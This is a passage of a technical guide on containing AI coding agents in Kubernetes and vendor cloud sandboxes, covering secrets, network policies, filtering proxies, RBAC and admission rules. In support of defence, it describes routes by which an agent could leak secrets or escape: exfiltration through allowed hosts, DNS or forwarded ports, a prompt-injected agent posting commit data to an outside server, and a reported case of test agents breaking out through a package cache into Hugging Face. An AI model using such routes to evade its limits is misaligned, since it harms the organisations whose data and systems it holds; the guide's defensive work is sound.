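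Copilot's secrets, by contrast, are present while the model is running. GitHub limits the damage with a separate store. According to *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets only secrets that an administrator has saved for agents, not those for pipelines or Codespaces. GitHub masks the values in session logs, but commands can still read them. The firewall is the main obstacle to sending them out, but GitHub says it covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. An administrator should therefore assume that the agent can leak any secret in that store.

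Anthropic keeps network secrets outside the machine, so the agent can use the service a key gives access to but can't take the key itself. Anyone who uses the environment can read ordinary environment variables, though. Even with network access switched off, Claude Code still has to communicate with Anthropic's API, and Anthropic says that data may leave the machine that way.

Cursor's cloud agents are the most open of the four. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, they run in isolated virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, have internet access by default, and execute all terminal commands without asking for approval. Customers can restrict which domains the agents can reach.

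Vendors also change their defaults. Soon after Claude Code's cloud service appeared, InfoQ (2025) reported that the proxy for GitHub traffic checked that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes the same limit. The current version says that the proxy blocks branch deletions and tags but doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and it directs customers to GitHub's own branch rules. A company that approved the tool early on may be relying on a control that no longer exists. Anthropic has also added a protection since the earlier version, a store for secrets. According to GitHub, Copilot can push to only one branch.

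A vendor may also run one agent in more than one environment. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced cloud sandboxes, a lighter alternative to Actions that inherits the policies set for the Copilot agent. But GitHub's documentation says the agent's firewall works only in the Actions environment. A team that moves to cloud sandboxes should test whether blocked addresses are still blocked.

### Building containers inside a workspace

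The checkout service runs as a container, so a developer who changes it will want to build and test its image. Docker's standard builder runs as a background service with root privileges. Inside a pod, it normally needs a privileged container, which has nearly the same access to the node as a program outside any container. Running the builder this way undoes most of the hardening in the previous section, and the agent in the workspace gets the same access as the developer.

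Some image builders, such as Buildah, can work without root by using user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user act as root within a closed group of processes. Ubuntu restricts this feature because it exposes kernel code in which attackers have repeatedly found flaws. Codex's Linux sandbox also needs user namespaces. For cases where the sandbox fails inside a container, Vaughan's *Cloud Development Environments for AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the options of lifting the restriction or running Codex with its sandbox off. The restriction is a kernel setting, so lifting it on a shared node affects every pod there. Running without the sandbox is the better choice if the workspace has its own kernel and network rules, but a bad one otherwise.

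Virtual machines mostly avoid this dilemma. Each Codespace is a full Linux virtual machine with its own Docker service, and Claude's cloud sessions can run Docker too. Root access is then confined to the virtual machine. An organisation can get a similar result with Kata, or it can move image building out of workspaces to a separate service.

The checkout task may not need a container. The failing test needs a database, and Anthropic's standard machine includes PostgreSQL, which the agent can start as an ordinary program.

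### Long-lived workspaces and caches

NVIDIA's recommendation to keep code and secrets from accumulating matters most for workspaces that last for months. These collect clones of old projects, test data, saved logins, and passwords in the command history, without anyone deciding to keep them. A new agent started to fix one test can read all of it.

cc-deck's *Kubernetes Deploy Environment* shows how naturally this happens. The tool runs Claude Code in a pod with a persistent volume, 10 GB by default, and advertises that files, Git history and installed tools survive from one session to the next. For a developer, that is the point of the tool. It also means that an altered file survives. NVIDIA's red team mentions shell startup files, which run automatically at login, and Git settings that an attacker can change to redirect data. In a disposable workspace such a change lasts for one task.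 In a persistent one it is still there when the developer next logs in with full rights.

Deleting the workspace after each task solves this, and Vaughan gives it as a reason to use Codespaces for agents. But each new workspace has to install its libraries again unless there is a prebuild, and it lacks personal instructions, plugins and tool settings unless somebody has committed them to the repository. Unfinished work can also be lost. When Anthropic reclaims an idle machine, the user gets the conversation back on a new one, but not the commands or helper agents that were still running.

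Vendors try to make disposable environments less inconvenient by saving state, which brings back part of the risk. GitHub calls its cloud sandboxes ephemeral, but also says that stopping a session saves a snapshot of its files and environment variables, which remains until someone deletes the session. Users could easily assume that stopping a session also deletes this data.

Caches also carry changes from one person to another. On Codex's Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache. If the setup script installs a compromised library, a colleague's task later that day may start with it already on disk. Claude's snapshots last longer, about a week, but they don't include packages the agent installs during a session, so the setup script, which runs as root, is what needs protecting.

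After a bad package is found, the cache also needs to be cleared. Codex has a button to reset it. Editing Claude's setup script forces a rebuild for new sessions, but a paused session keeps its old disk until Anthropic reclaims the machine, so deleting paused sessions is safer. An organisation that makes its own prebuilds should build them only from merged code, and should never save a workspace as the starting point for others if an agent has used it.

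### Forwarded ports

Cloud development platforms forward ports inside the workspace to web addresses so that developers can view a running application in a browser. Access is usually limited to the workspace owner at first, but many platforms let the owner share the address with colleagues or with anyone who has the link. Development servers tend to have no login and to print detailed errors, sometimes including source code and settings, because they are designed for a single user.

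Forwarding can also undermine network limits. The traffic often travels through the platform's own connection to the workspace, so a rule that blocks the pod's other outgoing connections may not affect it. If the port is public, an agent with no internet access could still publish a file by serving it on that port. Administrators should disable public sharing for any workspace where an agent runs. They also need to restrict connections between pods, because otherwise other pods can reach the port without forwarding.

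### What a customer cannot check

The table above is based on the vendors' descriptions. Customers can check some of these themselves, for example by asking the agent to print its environment variables or contact a site that should be blocked. In Claude's cloud sessions, they have to run such tests through the agent because they don't get a shell of their own.

Customers can't verify other claims. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex runs in isolated containers, which could mean that each has its own kernel or that it shares one with another customer's task. Customers also can't see which version of the isolation software is running, how quickly the vendor patches it, or who at the vendor can read the session, and they can't confirm that a deleted machine and its snapshots are gone. Logs help only partly, because the vendor decides what goes into them, but they are getting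 fuller, at least for large customers. AInauten's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* reports that some GitHub enterprise customers can now access session data from all Copilot clients.

Outside researchers have the same difficulty. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, but it had to exclude Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot Workspace and Cursor's backend because their code was not open to inspection. The study covers how agents work, not their security, but a security reviewer would face the same obstacle.

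### Running a vendor's agent on one's own cluster

Some vendors now let customers supply the machines that run the agents. Claude Code's self-hosted environments, in public beta, run sessions in the customer's network, where they can use internal databases and registries. The customer can inspect the runtime, the network rules and the disks. Anthropic still receives the content of each session, including the code that the model reads.

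It also makes the customer responsible for isolation. Anthropic advises one new container per session, but its sample Kubernetes setup allows up to four simultaneous sessions from the same user in one container and sets no memory or processor limits. A team that copies the sample for production therefore gets weaker isolation than Anthropic advises. The customer also needs to block the container from reaching the cloud metadata address, through which a cloud machine can obtain its own credentials, because ordinary subnet rules don't cover it. Anthropic can't verify that the customer restricts outgoing connections.

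Any member of a customer's Anthropic organisation can start a session in any of the organisation's self-hosted environments, whereas only people with write access to a repository can set Copilot to work on it. If the checkout team gives its environment a database password, everyone in the company with a Claude account could potentially read it. On a fixed group of machines, any session's code can also read the long-lived secret that registers the machines, and could use it to pick up other people's sessions. Anthropic recommends starting machines on demand, which keeps that secret on a separate host that never runs user code.

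OpenAI similarly recommends separate environments for each user or workload when agents run on customers' machines, because agents that share an environment can access the same files and credentials. When customers run Copilot on their own runners, GitHub recommends using each machine for only one job. Customers must also turn off Copilot's built-in firewall, which doesn't work on those runners, and set up other network controls before the first task runs.

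## Limiting where an agent can connect

Even with the pod settings from the isolation section, the checkout agent can connect to any server on the internet and to the live checkout service. Egress control blocks these connections by limiting which outside addresses a workload may connect to. In a cluster, this usually takes two layers. Kubernetes network policies filter traffic by address and port, and a proxy outside the pod can also check domain names and, if it decrypts the traffic, individual requests.

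### Kubernetes network policies

A NetworkPolicy belongs to one namespace and selects pods by their labels, which are short tags that a pod's author attaches. It lists the connections those pods may make (egress) or accept (ingress). By default, pods can make and accept any connection, but once a policy selects a pod for egress, the pod can make only the connections that policy lists. Ingress is restricted separately in the same way, so a pod that accepts no incoming connections may still be able to send data anywhere.

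Network policies only add permissions. According to the Kubernetes documentation, when several policies select a pod, any connection that at least one of them allows is permitted, and the order doesn't matter. A NetworkPolicy can't contain a rule that denies a connection. If a colleague adds a policy that allows all egress in the namespace, perhaps to get a build working, the agent's strict policy stays in place and looks correct but no longer restricts where the agent can connect.

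A connection between two pods must be allowed at both ends. A rule can identify the other end by pod labels, namespace labels or a range of IP addresses, but not by a domain name such as github.com. It can also limit the ports. Kubernetes advises using address ranges only for destinations outside the cluster, because pod addresses change. Outside addresses change too, so a hand-written list for a public package registry soon goes out of date.

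The API server stores network policies, but the network plugin, the component that connects pods to each other, has to enforce them. Not every plugin does, so the API server can accept a policy that has no effect. The reliable way to check is to start a pod under the policy and try to connect from it to an address that the policy should block.

Network policies leave gaps even when the plugin enforces them. A pod can always connect to the node it runs on, so the agent can reach any service listening there. The rules cover TCP and UDP, which nearly all software uses, but plugins differ in how they handle other protocols, such as ICMP, which the ping command uses. Most plugins also ignore policies for pods that run directly on the node's network.

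A network plugin needs a moment to process a new policy, and a pod that starts in the meantime may run unprotected. The Kubernetes API doesn't show when the plugin has finished. Once it has, every new pod is isolated from the moment it starts. A team should create the policies well before it launches the first agent, and not in the same script.

### A policy for the checkout agent

The checkout agent needs four kinds of access, and only the test database is inside the cluster. The policy below sends everything else through a filtering proxy, a program that forwards connections only to approved destinations.

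The agent also needs to reach the cluster's DNS server, which translates names into addresses. A policy that denies traffic by default blocks DNS too, so even permitted connections fail because the pod can't look up the address of the proxy or the database.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}                  # every pod in this namespace
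  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]   # no rules follow, so nothing may connect
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: checkout-agent-out
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: checkout-agent
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:                            # the cluster's DNS server
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
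      podSelector:                 # no hyphen here: both must match
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:                            # the filtering proxy, in its own namespace
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
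          app: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 3128}
  - to:                            # the test database
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: checkout-test-db
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 5432}
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: checkout-test-db-in
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: checkout-test-db
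  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:                          # only the agent may connect
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: checkout-agent
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 5432}
```

The last object is necessary because the first one also stops the database from accepting connections. The agent's pod must carry the label `app: checkout-agent`, which the Sandbox fragment in the isolation section doesn't yet set. DNS servers carry a different label on some clusters.

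In the DNS rule, the namespace and the pod label form a single entry, so a destination has to match both. An extra hyphen in front of `podSelector` would split the entry in two and let the agent reach every pod in the `kube-system` namespace on the DNS port. In a rule without ports, it would let the agent reach them on any port. `kubectl describe` shows how Kubernetes has interpreted a policy.

With these objects in place, the agent can't connect to the live checkout service. It can't reach the Kubernetes API either, unless the API server runs on the agent's own node, as it does on a single-machine test cluster.

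METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, uses the same pattern for the agents it tests. Its *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Kubernetes sandboxes that can initially reach only the cluster's DNS and the other pods in the same test. At the standard level, a task's definition can specify internet access. At the strict level, the person who runs the tests lists the permitted hosts, and if the list is empty, the system refuses any task that specifies internet access. The strict level is the better model for a company because the platform team decides which hosts agents can reach. If the setting were in the checkout repository, anyone who could change the repository could open the network.

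### Rules that name domains

Kubernetes' developers are adding support for domain names, but to a newer object called ClusterNetworkPolicy, which an administrator applies across the cluster. It can deny connections explicitly, and rules in its Admin tier take precedence over the policies that teams write in their own namespaces, so a colleague's allow-all policy can't cancel them. On 2 June 2026, Seetharaman (2026) announced its v1alpha2 version in *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, with support from the plugins Calico and Kube-OVN, and expected a beta around the KubeCon North America conference. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview* that Google added the object to its managed Kubernetes service in August, as a preview for version 1.36 and later.

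The domain rules are less mature than the object they belong to. At the end of November 2026, their design proposal, Kubernetes' *NPEP-133*, still had the status "Implementable", and the field was experimental. The field accepts up to 25 domain names per entry, including wildcards for all subdomains.

Many plugins enforce such rules by monitoring DNS responses. When the agent looks up an allowed name, the plugin records the address in the response and permits connections to it until the DNS record expires. The plugin must rely only on responses from the cluster's official DNS server, because an attacker could otherwise forge a response that permits connections to any address.

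Domain rules can only allow connections, because the network plugin may not have a record of every address a domain name resolves to. A deny rule that missed an address would let traffic through to a forbidden site, while the same gap in an allow rule blocks some legitimate traffic.

Teams that need domain rules now can use the version offered by their network plugin or cloud provider. Calico and Cilium, another widely used plugin, already supported domain rules in 2023. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* documents a separate object for Google's service, and AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities* describes domain filters that application teams can set for their own pods. Because these formats differ, a team that changes providers has to rewrite its rules. The formats may converge, since Isovalent, the company behind Cilium,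 is aligning Cilium 1.20 with ClusterNetworkPolicy.

### Filtering proxies

A proxy receives the agent's outgoing requests, checks each destination and makes the approved connections itself. Programs usually find the proxy through an environment variable, but Anthropic warns that some, including those that use Node.js's standard `fetch` function, ignore it. In a pod with open network access, such a program bypasses the filter unnoticed. The network policy above makes its direct connections fail, which is why the proxy needs that policy. Most database drivers can't use a web proxy, which is another reason to run the test database inside the cluster.

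The proxy should run in its own pod. A network policy applies equally to all containers in a pod, so if the proxy ran in the agent's pod, the agent would share its internet access. Extra rules inside the pod could separate the two, but they would depend on a kernel that the agent also uses. The same weakness remained in Red Hat's combined test.

Most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can read only the hostname that the program states when it opens the connection. Vercel, a hosting company, filters its sandboxes' traffic by this hostname because the method also works for databases and other traffic that isn't HTTP. The sandbox built into Claude Code also relies on the stated hostname. Anthropic warns that code inside it may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one, which a proxy can't detect without decrypting the request.

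To inspect more of the traffic, the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. To do this, it presents its own certificate to the agent's programs in place of the real site's. The programs reject this certificate unless they trust the certificate authority that issued it, so the platform has to install the authority's certificate in the sandbox.

Cloudflare introduced a design of this kind in April 2026 for the sandboxes it rents out. Customers write short programs, called outbound Workers, that run on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. Web requests from the sandbox pass through these programs, which can log, change or refuse them, or attach a credential without exposing it to the agent.

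Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes giving each sandbox its own short-lived certificate authority. The certificate goes into the sandbox, while the private key stays in a helper process outside it. This is safer than using one authority for the whole company, because anyone who stole its key could impersonate any website to every sandbox. The runtime installs the certificate where common tools such as Git, curl and Node.js look for it, but tools that carry their own list of trusted authorities may still refuse to connect.

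Once the proxy can read requests, it can apply finer rules. Cloudflare's simplest example allows only GET requests, which normally retrieve data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar setting for Codex and gives an example in which Codex follows instructions in a fake bug report in a GitHub issue and posts the latest commit message to an outside server. Either a domain allowlist or a ban on POST requests would stop this. However, Git uses POST even to download a repository over HTTP, so a GET-only rule breaks cloning unless the proxy has a separate rule for the repository's address.

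Default settings can also leave gaps. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, sandboxes start with internet access, and the customer's program sees only traffic on ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports, so even a careful filter can leave every other port open. Turning off internet access in the settings closes the other ports, and the team can then allow individual hosts. Requests to an allowed host still go unfiltered unless that host has its own program or there is a catch-all program.

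### Open during installation, closed afterwards

An agent needs package registries while it installs libraries but often not while it edits code and runs tests. In Cloudflare's example, the customer's code opens access to GitHub and the JavaScript registry npm, runs the installation, and then blocks all web requests. It changes these rules from outside the sandbox, so nothing inside can undo them. If the agent itself runs in the sandbox, the final rule has to leave the model's API open.

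The open phase has the same weakness as Codex's setup phase, so the checkout project's secrets should not be in the pod while packages install. In the closed phase, if the fix needs a newer version of the payment library, the agent is stuck until something outside the pod reopens access to the registry. A launcher that installs one named package on request would be a reasonable compromise, provided somebody approves new packages.

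Allowing registry access only during installation is harder with network policies alone. The policies apply to the whole pod, so an init container, which runs before the main container, can reach the registry only if the main container can too. An operator could change the pod's label after the installation so that only a stricter policy applies. But depending on the network plugin, connections that are already open may survive the change, and a malicious package could keep one from the installation phase. It is simpler to install the libraries in a separate job that builds the agent's image, or to change the rules at a proxy that also closes old connections.

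Every such limit causes some inconvenience. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) notes that narrow egress rules break legitimate installations and that teams will be tempted to loosen them until the agent works again. An overly strict rule causes an error the same day, but a team may not notice an overly loose one until an incident. Docker sells sandboxes and policy tools, but this observation doesn't depend on its products. A team can reduce the temptation by logging what the proxy refuses during the first weeks and adding to the allowlist only the hosts that builds need.

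### What an allowlist lets through

Each kind of filter bases its decision on different information, and this determines what it misses.

| Filter | Decides by | Cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| NetworkPolicy | Address and port | Sites that share an address |
| Domain rule in a network plugin | Address from a DNS response | Sites that share an address |
| Proxy without decryption | Hostname the program states | Accounts on the same site, or a false hostname |
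| Proxy with decryption | Hostname, method, path and content | Ordinary requests and similar ones that carry stolen data |

Code hosts and package registries are the most common gap because they accept uploads. A rule that lets the checkout agent reach github.com for one repository also lets it reach every other repository there, including any that an attacker owns. Codex's preset list of common dependencies contains about 70 domains, including GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, npm and Docker's registry. Selecting the list makes builds work, but it also approves many sites where anyone can open an account. Anthropic says that any setup that permits outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read.

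In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says most allowlists fail at package installation because the public registries end up on them. He recommends an internal mirror, a company-run server that supplies packages to agents in place of the public registries. The company can also use the mirror to hold back unreviewed releases.

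Thakker is less optimistic about ordinary web requests. A GET request can carry data in its web address, so allowing only GET requests reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. He doesn't expect filters to recognise every such request, and would require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content can send anything out. The checkout agent reads output from outside libraries as soon as it runs the test, so his rule would apply to all its sessions. A workable version is to let the agent push to its one branch in the company's own repository, require a person to review the result, and block every other destination except the model's API and the mirror.

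Vercel notes that a few IP addresses can serve thousands of domains, because many sites use the same delivery network. A plugin that permits one of those addresses also permits the other sites behind it, a problem Kubernetes explicitly leaves unsolved in its domain rules. Some cloud storage services put every customer's files under one domain, so even an exact hostname doesn't identify the owner. Only a rule on the URL path can do that, and it requires decrypting the traffic.

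DNS lookups can carry data as well. When a DNS server doesn't know a name, it normally forwards the query until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so data in the name can reach that server even if no connection follows. Kubernetes' domain rules don't filter lookups, by design, so a pod that may connect only to kubernetes.io can still look up any other name. Cloudflare's stricter setting sends all lookups to Cloudflare's own DNS servers. This prevents the agent from choosing an attacker's server, but doesn't by itself stop Cloudflare's servers from forwarding queries.

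The policy for the checkout agent has the same weakness. It is fairly easy to fix, because the proxy looks up outside names itself and the agent needs only names inside the cluster. An administrator can give agents a DNS server that answers lookups for those names and refuses the rest. Agent Sandbox provides a sample installation that combines Cilium with a DNS proxy and a baseline DNS policy. E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, lets customers remove DNS altogether. Its firewall reads the hostname from each web request and makes the connection, and programs find the names they need in a local file. Without further configuration, lookups of names missing from that file may take 20 to 40 seconds to fail, which could slow a test suite badly.

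A proxy that checks only the domain name could also connect the agent to an internal service, because whoever controls an allowed domain decides which address it points to, and the proxy can often reach internal systems that the agent can't. Claude Code's proxy now refuses an allowed hostname that resolves to a local address, but before version 2.1.284 it connected to whatever address the name resolved to. Any team that builds its own proxy needs the same check.

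### A permitted service as the way out

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no direct internet access and got out through a previously unknown flaw in a package cache that OpenAI let them use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by agents of unknown origin, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part five days later. The agents were taking internal tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, but many companies also run coding agents in containers with a package mirror.

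The internal mirror that Thakker recommends is a good control because it closes the gap that public registries leave, which is the more likely problem for most teams. But the mirror is also a possible escape route, because it is a complex program that accepts requests from untrusted code and often has internet access. Docker acknowledges that its own sandboxes can't fix a vulnerable service that an agent is allowed to contact.

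OpenAI has since started to rebuild the network around its research agents. It is placing high-risk workloads behind two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure, so that if one fails, the other still blocks unauthorized outbound connections. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that those workloads can still reach. It is also adding controls that stop workloads, and any service they compromise, from changing their own network limits or creating new routes out.

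An ordinary Kubernetes team can copy much of this. The network policy and the proxy already form two layers, but they aren't independent if the agent runs in an ordinary container on the same node as the proxy, because a single kernel flaw could then defeat both. Running the agent in a microVM, or the proxy on a separate node, avoids this. Anthropic also recommends firewall rules in the cloud provider's network that block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy, which still work if the node is compromised.

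The mirror needs its own egress rules, which teams easily forget because they think of it as infrastructure rather than something an attacker might control. It should be able to connect only to the registries it copies, not to other systems inside the company. The checkout agent only needs to read packages, so its account shouldn't be able to upload them or change the mirror's settings. A stricter design removes the mirror's internet access and has a separate job copy in approved packages. New libraries then have to wait for the next copy, which is tolerable for a service like checkout that rarely adds any.

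Preventing an agent from loosening its own network restrictions mostly requires limiting permissions. Network policies only add access, so one new policy would be enough to open the pod's connections, and neither the agent's service account nor its launcher should be able to create or edit policies. The launcher also shouldn't choose the pod's labels, since a different label could put the pod under a looser policy. With Agent Sandbox, an administrator can fix the labels in the template.

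## Giving an agent narrow, short-lived credentials

The network rules above still let the checkout agent reach the code host, the model's API, a package mirror and the test database. Its credentials determine what it can do at each one. Narrow credentials limit the damage during a task, and giving them a short lifetime reduces how long a stolen copy is useful.

### Service account tokens

A pod proves its identity to the Kubernetes API with a service account token, a signed string that identifies the namespace, service account and pod. The API server checks the signature and looks up what RBAC allows that account to do. It doesn't check who is presenting the token, so a copy works for anyone who can connect to the API server.

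The token's audience and expiry time limit how someone could use a stolen copy. The audience names the service that should accept the token, and the API server rejects tokens meant for other services. Kubernetes writes a new token to the file in the pod before the old one expires, so a program that runs for hours has to reread the file. The API server also rejects a token after its pod is deleted.

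The pod's configuration requests a lifetime of about an hour for the token that Kubernetes mounts automatically. By default, however, API servers have extended this to as much as a year so that older programs that read the token file only once keep working. A copy taken from a long-lived workspace may therefore work for months. Some clusters also still hold tokens that never expire, which Kubernetes used to create for every service account and store as Secrets.

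The pod settings for the checkout agent already switch off automatic mounting of the service account token, as Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises. The pod's setting overrides the service account's, so if only the service account has mounting switched off, whoever writes the pod can switch it on again. The setting therefore belongs in the template that administrators control. The agent should also have its own service account with no roles, so that a token mounted by mistake is nearly useless.

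### Rights that are wider than they look

An RBAC Role is a list of rules, each combining verbs such as "get" or "patch" with types of object, as Red Hat's *5 Kubernetes RBAC mistakes you must avoid* explains. A RoleBinding gives the Role to a user or service account within one namespace. Like network policies, the rules only add permissions.

Several rights include more than their names suggest. Kubernetes warns about these, among others:

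| Right | What the holder also gets |
|---|---|
| List or watch Secrets | The contents of the Secrets, not just their names |
| Create pods, or objects that manage pods | The namespace's Secrets and storage, and the rights of any service account there |
| Create service account tokens | Tokens for accounts that already exist |
| Get on a node's proxy interface | Commands in every pod on that node, with no audit log or admission control |
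| Patch a namespace | Labels that may put it under looser pod security or network rules |

Wildcards are risky because they also cover object types that don't exist yet. A role written two years ago with a wildcard would let its holder create Agent Sandbox's objects today, although nobody decided that it should. Reusing names is also risky. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a new user with a deleted user's name inherits the old rights. The same can happen with service accounts, so a team that creates an account for each agent task should delete the account's RoleBindings when it deletes the account.

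The Kubernetes documentation describes the boundaries inside a namespace as weak and recommends separate namespaces for workloads that need different levels of trust. The shop should therefore keep agents out of the namespace that holds the live checkout service and its payment keys.

### A restart agent that can reach Secrets

The shop may also want an agent that restarts the live checkout service when it hangs. CNCF uses a restart agent as its example of narrow permissions. The agent gets a Role in one namespace that allows get, list and patch on Deployments, the objects that describe which image a service runs and in how many copies. A restart is a patch, so the agent doesn't need permission to create or delete anything. CNCF concludes that even an attacker who fully controls the agent can't use it to read Secrets, access other namespaces or delete workloads.

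CNCF's main point, that the Role is much safer than administrator rights, is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Restarting a Deployment changes one annotation (a free-form note) in its pod template, and Kubernetes then replaces the pods. Permission to patch the Deployment also allows changes to the rest of the template, including the image, the command, the Secrets to load and the service account. RBAC can restrict a rule to named objects, but not to particular fields within them.

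A hijacked agent could therefore change the template so that the next pod loads one of the namespace's Secrets and runs a program that sends it out. RBAC would not stop this, because the agent never requests a Secret from the API server.

Kubernetes' warning is about permission to create workloads, which CNCF's Role does not grant. That makes little difference here, because Kubernetes' own controllers create the new pods from whatever template they find. The controllers become a confused deputy, using their right to create pods on behalf of an agent that lacks it.

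CNCF's other two assurances are also weaker than they sound. An agent that can't delete the checkout service can still scale it to zero copies. The agent could also reach other namespaces if any service account in its own namespace has rights there, or if the cluster permits privileged pods. Enforcing the "restricted" profile blocks privileged pods, but it doesn't stop a pod from loading a Secret or using another service account.

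### An admission rule for restarts

One fix is to keep the Role as it is and have the API server check each change. The policy below applies to a restart agent whose service account is in the `agents` namespace. It compares the Deployment before and after the change and rejects the change if anything important other than the restart annotation differs.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
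kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail                # refuse the change if a check cannot run
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]         # a patch counts as an update
      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: restart-agent              # the rule ignores everyone else
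    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:agents:restart-agent'
  variables:
  - name: before
    expression: oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})
  - name: after
    expression: object.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})
  validations:
  # image, command, Secrets and service account stay the same
  - expression: object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec
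  # so do the labels, which network policies use to select pods
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.template.metadata.?labels ==
      oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?labels
  # only the restart annotation may be new or different
  - expression: >-
      variables.after.all(k, k == 'kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt' ||
      (k in variables.before && variables.after[k] == variables.before[k]))
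  - expression: variables.before.all(k, k in variables.after)
  # the number of copies and the way they roll out stay the same
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.replicas == oldObject.spec.replicas &&
      object.spec.strategy == oldObject.spec.strategy &&
      object.spec.?paused == oldObject.spec.?paused &&
      object.spec.?minReadySeconds == oldObject.spec.?minReadySeconds
  # so do the Deployment's own labels, annotations and owner
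  - expression: >-
      object.metadata.?labels == oldObject.metadata.?labels &&
      object.metadata.?annotations == oldObject.metadata.?annotations &&
      object.metadata.?ownerReferences == oldObject.metadata.?ownerReferences
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: restart-only
spec:
  policyName: restart-only
  validationActions: [Deny]
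```

The other annotations need checking because some clusters run tools that add secrets or extra containers to a pod based on its annotations. Before relying on the policy, the team should test that an ordinary restart succeeds and that an image change fails.

The rule covers only one account name, so it doesn't restrict a second account that someone gives the agent. A restart can also start different software if the Deployment refers to its image by a tag that has since moved to another version. Using the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, prevents this.

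### A broker with one operation

The other repair takes the agent's Kubernetes permissions away. A small service in the cluster, the broker, holds the right to patch the Deployment and offers a single operation, which is to restart a named service. The agent's pod gets a token that only the broker accepts:

```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: restart-agent
  automountServiceAccountToken: false    # no token for the Kubernetes API
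  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example/restart-agent:1.0
    volumeMounts:
    - name: broker-token
      mountPath: /var/run/broker
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: broker-token
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          audience: restart-broker       # the API server refuses this token
          expirationSeconds: 600         # ten minutes, the shortest allowed
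          path: token
```

When a request arrives, the broker checks with the API server that the token is valid for the audience `restart-broker`. It then checks that this agent may restart this service and makes the patch itself. The broker can also enforce limits that RBAC cannot express, such as one restart every ten minutes or none during a release.

But somebody has to maintain the broker, and it has the same broad patch permission that caused the problem, so the admission rule should apply to the broker's account too. For a single restart agent, the admission rule alone is enough and takes less work. A broker becomes worthwhile once agents need several operations or the team wants to limit how often they run.

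### Exchanging a cluster identity for cloud credentials

Suppose the checkout tests read sample orders from a cloud storage bucket. The simplest way to allow this is to put a cloud access key in the pod, where it works until someone revokes it. Workload identity avoids storing a key. The platform attests who the workload is, and the cloud provider exchanges that identity for a temporary credential:

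1. An administrator registers the cluster with the cloud account as a trusted issuer of identities. The cloud provider can then fetch the cluster's public keys and check signatures on its tokens.
2. The administrator creates a cloud role that can only read the bucket. A condition on the role admits only the service account `checkout-agent` in the namespace `agents`, with a token whose audience is the cloud provider's token service.
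3. Kubernetes places such a token in the agent's pod.
4. The cloud provider's client library sends it to the token service, which checks the signature, audience, expiry and account name.
5. The token service returns a credential for the role, typically valid for an hour by default. The library repeats the exchange when it needs a new one.

Mistakes are most costly in the role's condition. If it accepts any service account in the cluster, every pod can read the bucket.

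The agent's process holds both the identity token and the cloud credential, so malicious code can copy either and use it elsewhere until it expires. Cloudflare considers it an advantage that a platform can invalidate the identity token when the agent's task ends, but this helps only if the receiving service checks with the issuer that the token is still valid. Many services check only the signature and expiry time, so they accept the token until it expires, even if the pod has been deleted.

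Cloudflare mainly objects that many services don't accept such identities, so a platform team has to write its own exchange service for each one. Inside the cluster, CNCF suggests SPIFFE/SPIRE, which gives each workload a cryptographic identity. For services outside the cluster, such as code hosts and ticketing systems, it suggests Keycloak.

### The cloud metadata address

Kubernetes nodes get cloud credentials from the metadata address and use them for tasks such as downloading images. A pod on the node may also be able to get these credentials, because its request comes from the same machine. An agent in that pod would then have the node's permissions as well as those of its own role, however narrow that role is. Docker lists cloud metadata access among the steps in the Hugging Face intrusion.

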